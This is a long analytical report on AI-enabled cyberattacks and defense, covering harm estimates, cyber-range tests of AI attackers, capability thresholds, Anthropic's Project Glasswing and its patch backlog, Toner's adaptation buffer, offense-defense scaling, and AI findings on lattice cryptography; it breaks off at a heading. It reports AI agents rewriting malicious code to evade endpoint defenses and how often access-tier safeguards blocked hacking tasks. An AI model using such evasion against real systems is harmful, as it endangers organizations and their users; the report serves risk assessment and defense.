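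This test lets defenders reduce only the harm that AI adds. But a filter that catches fraudulent emails written by AI will also catch some written by people. With the AI model in public use, total harm in the calculation is $567.9 billion. If better defenses cut all of it by 12%, it would return to its level before the model existed, $500 billion. If harm per success instead rose by 10% everywhere, because companies had become more dependent on vulnerable systems, the total would rise by another $57 billion. These percentages are invented, but they show that a change of about a tenth in the rest of the world can alter total harm by almost as much as the calculation attributes to AI.

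Whether the 12% reduction makes the model safe to release depends on whether defenders need the model to build the better defenses. If they do, its benefits to defenders roughly cancel its benefits to attackers, but if they could have built the defenses without it, releasing it still adds about $60 billion of harm. Anterola and colleagues call a parallel calculation for defenders "necessary work, not an optional extension".

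### Strengthening one phase of an attack

Anterola and colleagues break an intrusion into phases, such as getting in, gaining control of a computer, moving to other computers and stealing data. They multiply the chances of success at each phase to get the chance that the whole intrusion succeeds. Because the chances are multiplied, defenders in this model can offset AI's help at every phase by strengthening their defences at just one, as in the five-step attack described earlier.

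Suppose an attack has five phases, each with a 60% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If AI raises the chance at each phase to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If defenders then reduce the chance at one phase to 20%, perhaps by requiring a physical security key to reach other computers, the attack's overall chance of success falls back to about 8% (0.8⁴ × 0.2).

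Attackers will look for a way around that phase, however. If an alternative route works with probability *r*, and the two routes succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting past the phase is

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − *r*)

| Chance that the alternative works | Chance of passing the phase | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 8% |
| 20% | 36% | 15% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% |
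| 75% | 80% | 33% |

Defenders lose two-thirds of their gain if attackers have an alternative that works half the time, and all of it if the alternative works three-quarters of the time. An estimate made before the defense existed could therefore be four times too high, and an estimate that gives the defense full credit could be four times too low.

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for the first phase, where an attacker can get in through either phishing or a software flaw. AI may also help attackers find alternatives. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, some AI systems altered their malicious code to get past the defenses on individual computers. But the systems were still unreliable over long attacks and left warning signs that defenders could notice.

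### A network without defenders

The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that Folkerts and colleagues described in a 2026 paper on multi-step attacks. The range has about 20 computers in four connected subnetworks. An AI agent must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

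| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), while the other models' averages are for budgets of up to 100 million. Larger budgets improved results, with no sign of leveling off. Results also vary between model versions and tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed the attack three times in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six in ten for the later version and three in ten for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, Anterola and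 colleagues use OpenAI's figure of two in ten.

The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. The attack also begins after someone has gained access to the network. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anterola and colleagues still put the chance that an attempt on a large company succeeds at six in ten. This in effect assumes that the attacker always gets in and nobody responds.

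When they multiply Barrett and colleagues' ransomware estimates for each phase, they get 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% rate from the range. They call the gap an open question and keep 60% in the main calculation. With 8.4%, attacks on large companies would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

An experiment suggests how much leaving out active defenders could matter. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that repaired weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The attackers achieved 41% to 100% of their goals when alone, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% against defenders. In a military intelligence exercise, they took over all 16 computers when alone and none when the defenders were active.

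The defenders did less well on a simulated company network. The stronger defending model slowed the attackers to a third of their speed and cut the number of computers they took over by 45%. A smaller model detected the attackers ten times faster, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. As a result, the attackers took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender. The lead authors work for the company that makes the smaller model, though they report this failure plainly.

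Anterola and colleagues said they would need to reconsider their conclusion if defensive AI stopped intrusions into large companies. The experiment shows that AI defenders can sometimes stop intrusions in a simulation, where one strategy gave the defender full control of every machine. A real company may hesitate to give an AI that much control, and its old software may be harder to repair. The experiment is stronger evidence that 60% is too high for a company with AI defenders than it is for any particular lower figure.

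### A threshold of one completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose that a company add safeguards once its model can complete the whole 32-step attack at all. Testers would set the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance, and give the model 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

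To keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, they calculate a confidence interval for the completion rate and require its lower end to be above zero. But with the method they specify, Clopper–Pearson, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95% interval with a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three completions in ten.

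The threshold also depends little on the dollar calculation. The calculation gives about $49.9 billion in added harm from public access even for a model that never completes the attack, because phishing and fraud make up most of the total. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, since they justify it by the fact that no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

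A fixed range makes models from different years comparable, but it eventually stops distinguishing between the strongest ones. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the whole simulation.

### Risk models that include defenders

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose another way to set thresholds, using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts can combine test results, incident reports and expert judgment to estimate the probability of harm, then update the estimate when new evidence arrives. A threshold would be a probability of harm that society is unwilling to accept. They apply the approach to phishing, covering defenders'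 use of AI as well as attackers'.

Suppose an AI-written phishing message succeeds 12% of the time against an old email filter and 4% of the time against a new one. If half of companies have the new filter, the overall chance of success is 8%. If a survey then finds that 90% have it, the estimate falls to 4.8%, even though the AI system has not changed.

A standard Bayesian network can't represent an arms race directly, because its arrows cannot form a loop. New filters can affect the success of phishing, but that success cannot lead companies to buy better filters. One solution is to repeat the network for each month, so that attacks in January affect filters in February, which affect attacks in March. This requires many more probabilities. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations, and an effect with ten causes needs 1,024.

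The workshop review by Jackson and colleagues discusses agent-based models as an alternative. These models simulate individual attackers and defenders who react to one another. The review also recommends comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but still show that the same defense would prevent most of it, which could be enough to decide where to spend money.

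Any of these approaches would need repeatedly collected data about defenders as well as AI systems. For the ten pathways, analysts would need to measure how quickly companies fix flaws, how soon they notice intruders, how many use defensive AI and how much each successful attack costs them. Analysts would also need to count failed attacks. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) covers the newer FBI figure, but reported losses could rise because of more attempts, a higher success rate, costlier attacks or more victims filing complaints. Incident databases also seldom record what part AI played.

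Jackson and colleagues suggest listing the assumption behind each number, with the evidence for it, so analysts know what to revise when something changes. Most workshop participants preferred to update a model after an important event, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on fixed dates. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. Results from those ranges would be a good reason to revise the 60% success rate, which comes from a network that nobody was defending.

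## Project Glasswing and the time defenders have before a capability spreads

In their central calculation, Anterola and colleagues assume that defenders don't use AI. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders use it. The company had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. Instead of selling the model to everyone, Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. How much this improves security depends on how much defenders can repair before other developers build similar models.

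### Nine weeks before a public release

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

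According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. AISI's independent tests confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones.

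On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that a week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use.

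Through Fable 5, the public could use the model but not its hacking abilities, because safeguards blocked cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic then widened access to those abilities in stages. In August, it began building the successor to Mythos Preview into security products, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). Customers of these products receive finished results, such as suggested repairs, and cannot ask the model for an attack.

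In October Anthropic introduced three levels of direct access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the safeguards on one model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed on 50 hacking tasks. For customers outside the program, they blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 for teams approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to test systems by attacking them. With that last kind of access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. At that level, protection against misuse depends mostly on Anthropic's judgment of who its customers are. OpenAI also runs a trusted-access program, and Axios describes the two companies as a new center of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

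### Flaws found and flaws repaired

On May 22 Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. By October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the program uncovered between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software through October. It said that, so far, more than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. These figures rely on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large.

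These totals don't show how many flaws the partners repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source work. For open-source projects, Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and tracks what happens next. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the public figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

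| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be false alarms.

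People are the bottleneck at every stage. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic then had to write reports, and maintainers had to design repairs that did not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones.

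Companies that repair their own code move much faster because they do not need to persuade a volunteer to look at a stranger's report. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws.

Outside critics thought Anthropic presented the program too favorably. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in September for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

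VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the number on the summary dashboard. Cornelißen thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. On either count, far fewer vulnerabilities have been repaired than discovered.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to criminals, which would make Glasswing less valuable than the totals suggest. Defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them, which would make Glasswing a success. Attackers may also not have caught up yet. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

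### How large the advance was

A head start helps defenders more if the restricted model can do something that public models can't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. An attacker needs both, since knowing that a program mishandles its memory isn't enough to take control of the computer.

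Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index of exploitation ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing partners received.

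The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws entering the public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI's parallel program, Daybreak, added to companies' spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

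The data-transfer software curl was a harder test for Mythos Preview because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. The model reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model was probably better at finding flaws mainly in that it raised fewer false alarms and could better judge which flaws mattered. Both save scarce human time, though Garrity's later comparison suggests that the model still judged severity poorly.

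If this reading is right, defenders outside Glasswing could already use public models to find large numbers of flaws without an invitation, and restricting Mythos Preview mainly limited access to the ability to turn flaws into attacks. Defenders use that ability to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers depend on it more.

### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the period that Glasswing tried to use. It is the limited time between knowing that people will soon be able to misuse a capability and the capability becoming widely available. The buffer starts when somebody can clearly forecast the capability, which may be well before a model has it, and ends when attackers can get the capability without the developer's permission.

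Toner bases the idea on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best model at any moment, such as limiting how many companies can build one. Training the best model takes more computing power every year, so a government can concentrate on a few enormous data centers. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice break into a power grid. Once someone has reached that level, the cost of reaching it falls quickly, so a government has to watch more and more people.

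If a model costs *C* to train today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years the cost is

*C* / *f*ᵗ

To use invented figures, if a model cost $100 million to build and the cost of matching it fell by two-thirds each year, matching it would cost about $1.2 million after four years and $15,000 after eight. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb makers needed less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

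Most attackers will not need to train a model. Once any developer publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves), everyone else pays only to run it. Defenders' lead time therefore usually ends when a developer first publishes the weights of a model with the capability, long before training one becomes cheap.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay publishing dangerous models so that it ends later, and better forecasts and tests can let defenders start work earlier. She also wants defenders to use the time for much more than fighting AI with AI. In cybersecurity, this includes work such as training the companies that run critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack. Glasswing has mostly paid for finding and repairing flaws.

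### How long the buffer for Mythos Preview might last

Forecasts differ from past lags on how soon others would match the model that Anthropic restricted in April. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, compares general ability, where the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models, have historically been about six months to a year behind. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is specifically about hacking. Any reading of Anterola and colleagues' results on restricted access has to take that estimate into account.

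| Basis of the estimate | When others would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| AISI's lag for open-weight models on hacking, 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Rescorla's lag for Chinese models in general, 6–12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| Anthropic's June forecast for many other companies, 6–12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

These ranges could be too early, because Mythos Preview was unusually advanced. If an ordinary frontier model would have reached its level about seven months later, and open-weight models follow ordinary frontier models by another four to seven months, the buffer would end between March and June 2027. But the lags could shrink, because they come from a period when AI contributed less to AI research than it does now.

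A single release could close much of the remaining gap, even if its developer takes precautions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-weight model scores 30% on a hacking test and its successor would score 90%. If removing material about cyberattacks from the successor's training data lowers its score to 80%, the precaution eliminates only a sixth of the gain. Someone with material on cyberattacks could also retrain the open-weight model to try to restore what the developer left out, and Rescorla notes that such retraining is cheap compared with building the model.

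Some open-weight models were close behind by the summer. Rescorla cites measurements in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was competitive on some tasks. In November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its release does not show that attackers can now do everything Mythos Preview can.

By that time, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If K3.1 Pro or a model like it can find the rest, attackers have been able to find many unpatched flaws since the autumn. A risk estimate made in April would have been wrong if it assumed either that none of these flaws would be patched by then or that a seven-month head start would be enough to patch most of them.

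### When both sides search harder

AI makes searching for software flaws cheaper for everyone. In November, *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported on a single $1.2 million run in which an OpenAI system built 948 programs that each take complete control of a computer running Linux, at about $1,270 per program. The system also wrote a repair for every flaw. It is not obvious whether the world would be safer if attackers and defenders both did much more of this work.

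In their 2019 paper *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. They found that in some kinds of conflict, further investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a land war, for example, a small defending army leaves most of a long border unguarded, so adding troops to both sides gives the attacker more chances to get through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, additional attackers have no gaps to get through.

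Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in software. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently. Defenders then repair a share *s* of the flaws they find. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*)

The table gives the result for a program with 1,000 flaws. The last column uses the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November.

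| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 470 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 | 803 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 | 872 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the number of usable flaws rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls almost to zero. If defenders repair only a share *s* of what they find, the peak comes later, when *p*, the share of flaws each side finds, reaches 1/(2*s*). If *s* is one half or less, the number keeps rising however good the search becomes, so in this simple model better search tools eventually help defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find.

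The same logic applies to a head start. Suppose defenders can find half of the flaws while attackers can still find only a tenth. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers have 50 usable flaws instead of the 90 they would have if both sides found a tenth. If defenders repair only 12% of what they find, attackers have 94 instead of 99. Giving defenders Mythos Preview early helps much less if they lack the people to repair what it finds.

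The formula leaves out several things. Real searches are not independent, since two groups using similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who repair them quickly. Maintainers or other researchers had already fixed 18 of the publicly disclosed flaws before Anthropic reported them. But developers keep adding code with new flaws, so there are always more to find. An attacker may also need only one useful flaw, so cutting the number from 90 to 10 may help less than it appears to.

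Curl seemed close to the point where defenders win, because years of checking had left Mythos Preview little to find. Later scans weakened that impression somewhat. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports from Anthropic about curl, and the maintainers decided that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities. Even so, repeated searching and quick repair have left curl with far fewer easy targets than most software.

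### Well-funded software makers and everyone else

A computer's protection depends on the developer writing a repair and the user installing it. Suppose a browser's maker repairs 95% of the flaws it finds, and 95% of users install the update in time. The effective share repaired is about 90%, and more searching will eventually help. If a medical device's maker repairs 60% and 40% of hospitals update in time, the effective share is 24%, so in the model above, more searching on both sides makes those hospitals less safe. These figures are invented, but such organizations do differ in how quickly they adopt new tools.

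Glasswing began with the organizations best able to use it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare were not well represented in the first group, and it recruited from those industries for the second. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited by Techzine. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Every partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

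Both criteria make sense for a dangerous model that only a few organizations can have. Repairing software that millions of people use protects many organizations outside Glasswing, and giving the model to a badly secured partner could help someone steal it. But the criteria favor large suppliers over an individual hospital or school district, and organizations with the weakest defenses have the most trouble meeting the security requirements. Anthropic had approved about 200 organizations by June, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

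Small organizations can also protect themselves with basic measures that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends multi-factor authentication and detailed network logs, among others. A school can use both without an advanced model, though someone has to set them up and read the logs.

Shorter deadlines for repairs will widen the gap between fast and slow organizations. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) describes a policy adopted in November by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software. The team will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if nobody has repaired it, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028. This puts pressure on slow software makers and is sensible if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway. But the published details also help attackers,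 and a water utility that updates its controllers once a year will be exposed for longer.

AI can also help with repairs, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write them. Someone still has to check AI-written repairs, because they can introduce new flaws. The hardest step for AI to speed up is the last one, when a hospital takes a machine out of service to install the new software.

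### Restricting models or strengthening defenses

If the slowest defenders cannot adapt in time, one answer is to stop the capability from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for preventing more people from getting a weapon. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would stop the public from misusing the models that remain available.

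The case for nonproliferation is that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or create a biological weapon, and some people would try. Society is not prepared to stop every attempt, and one success could kill thousands or millions. Toner accepts all of this but rejects the conclusion that indefinite restriction is the only solution. That conclusion depends on society staying unprepared, and she thinks governments and companies can change that more easily than they can stop the cost of a given capability from falling.

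The journalist Derek Thompson also favors strong government action. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has so far affected the economy slowly, like other technologies. But he thinks its dangers are abnormal, because models acquire abilities that even their developers did not foresee. In his view, this justifies "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

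Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, and if a cheaper training method makes that barrier ineffective, a society that has not invested in other defenses will suffer more.

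They expect restrictions on AI to grow more intrusive, since open-weight models are only months behind. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of reach for years would have to control which models people could publish and perhaps who could use the closed ones. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals hide their messages. The government later lifted many of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

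Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence for resilience comes from older tools for finding software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program down each possible path. Both have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can use them for free. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need extraordinary treatment when society absorbed these tools without it.

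The comparison is strong evidence that free access to a superhuman search tool doesn't have to end in disaster. It works less well for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview made its clearest advance. After a fuzzer reports a crash, an expert still has to work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the exploit. Mythos Preview can often do that work too, so attackers need much less of the expertise that had limited their number. The new models can also find flaws that heavy automated testing missed, such as the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg.

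The older tools mostly helped organizations with programmers who could run them and fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan recognize this, and describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as underdefended and at real risk. They call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at such places, and for rewards to people who report flaws in products beyond those of tech companies. They also admit that the early transition to the internet was not smooth, since teenagers were able to take down some of the largest websites.

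Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, is less confident that defenders will soon have the advantage. In his July 2026 draft for policymakers, he judges that the situation favors attackers and may keep doing so for some time, despite some progress in using AI for defense. He considers it impractical to keep AI from sophisticated attackers, because safeguards on closed models are only modestly effective and users can remove any safeguards from the open models that are already good enough for many attacks. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he concludes that policy has to concentrate on limiting the effects of misuse.

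These positions are closer on short delays than on permanent ones. Toner supports limited restrictions that lengthen a buffer, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release can give defenders time to prepare. Glasswing combined a restriction with an effort to strengthen defenses. The two sides disagree mainly about how to help organizations that need years to prepare when a restriction can give them only months. Supporters of nonproliferation would try to make the restriction last, which would increasingly limit everyone's freedom to build and use AI. Supporters of resilience would try to speed up adaptation, relying on governments that have so far done little of the necessary work. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on a policymaking process in the United States that gives too many people a veto. That makes their own remedy uncertain, because defenses could stay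 much as they are even when better ones are available and affordable.

### If new capabilities arrive faster than defenses

Toner admits that her strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Infrastructure companies might be too hard to reform in the time available. She does not "particularly like our chances" if society faces several new kinds of misuse within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises.

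The number of threats that defenders face at once depends on the pace of AI progress and the time each adaptation takes. Suppose a utility needs two years to adapt to a new kind of attack, and AI makes a new kind possible every six months. The utility will always be working on four adaptations at once. If AI progress doubles in speed, the utility will be working on eight, probably with the same staff. Each adaptation would then take longer, which would increase the number further. Glasswing has dealt with only one kind of capability so far, and some maintainers already received more reports than they could handle.

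Toner also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience adapting to technologies that give criminals or terrorists better tools, but none with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help with the risk that such machines escape human control, and she thinks this risk makes a stronger case for policies aimed at the frontier, such as limits on exports of the most advanced chips.

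## Cryptographic standards and the pace of replacing infrastructure

Most of the flaws that Project Glasswing uncovered were each a mistake in a single program, which its maker could correct. A weakness in a cryptographic standard affects every product that follows the standard, and there may be no mistake to correct if the underlying mathematical problem is simply easier than anyone knew. In late 2026 AI companies reported findings about both the cryptography that protects the internet now and the cryptography due to replace it. Cryptographers had already developed the replacement during years of preparing for quantum computers, but installing it everywhere was still going to take years.

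### What lattice cryptography is for

When a patient opens a hospital's website, public-key cryptography lets the browser and the hospital's server agree on a secret key over a connection that anyone can tap. It also provides a digital signature that lets the browser confirm it has reached the real hospital. Devices also check signatures to confirm that a software update came from the manufacturer. Most systems still use RSA or elliptic curves for key agreement, signatures, or both. These methods rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve.

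Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The leading kind uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Given a position slightly off the grid, it is very hard to find the nearest grid point without secret information about the grid. Many lattice systems express this as a set of equations with small errors:

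*b* = *As* + *e*

Here *A* and *b* are public tables of numbers, *s* is the secret, and *e* is a list of small random errors. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by the elimination method taught in school, but each step of elimination combines the errors, which grow until they hide the answer.

In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. "ML" stands for module lattice, a type of lattice in which the numbers in *A* follow a repeating structure. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster than with unstructured lattices, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Unstructured lattices may be open to fewer attacks.

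### Anthropic's four papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic obtained the results with unreleased Claude models. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

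Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on November 16. Their report, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out on the same day as the papers and concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the two standards.

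The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows only roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured piece of the lattice. Ignoring the enormous constants, if the number of steps were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If it were 2ⁿ, the same change would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the pieces larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more pieces, so this result does not apply directly to how they scale.

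The review group expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and designing systems so that operators can replace an algorithm quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. The usual hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so a weakness in elliptic curves would remove much of the protection that the hybrid adds.

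AI helped the defense here as well as the attack. The group considers the supporting results meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and a failed search by a capable attacker is evidence of security. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a practical weakness. If a search would find such a weakness half the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. This is a good reason for AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how hard they looked, as the group requests.

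### The weaknesses that nobody has published

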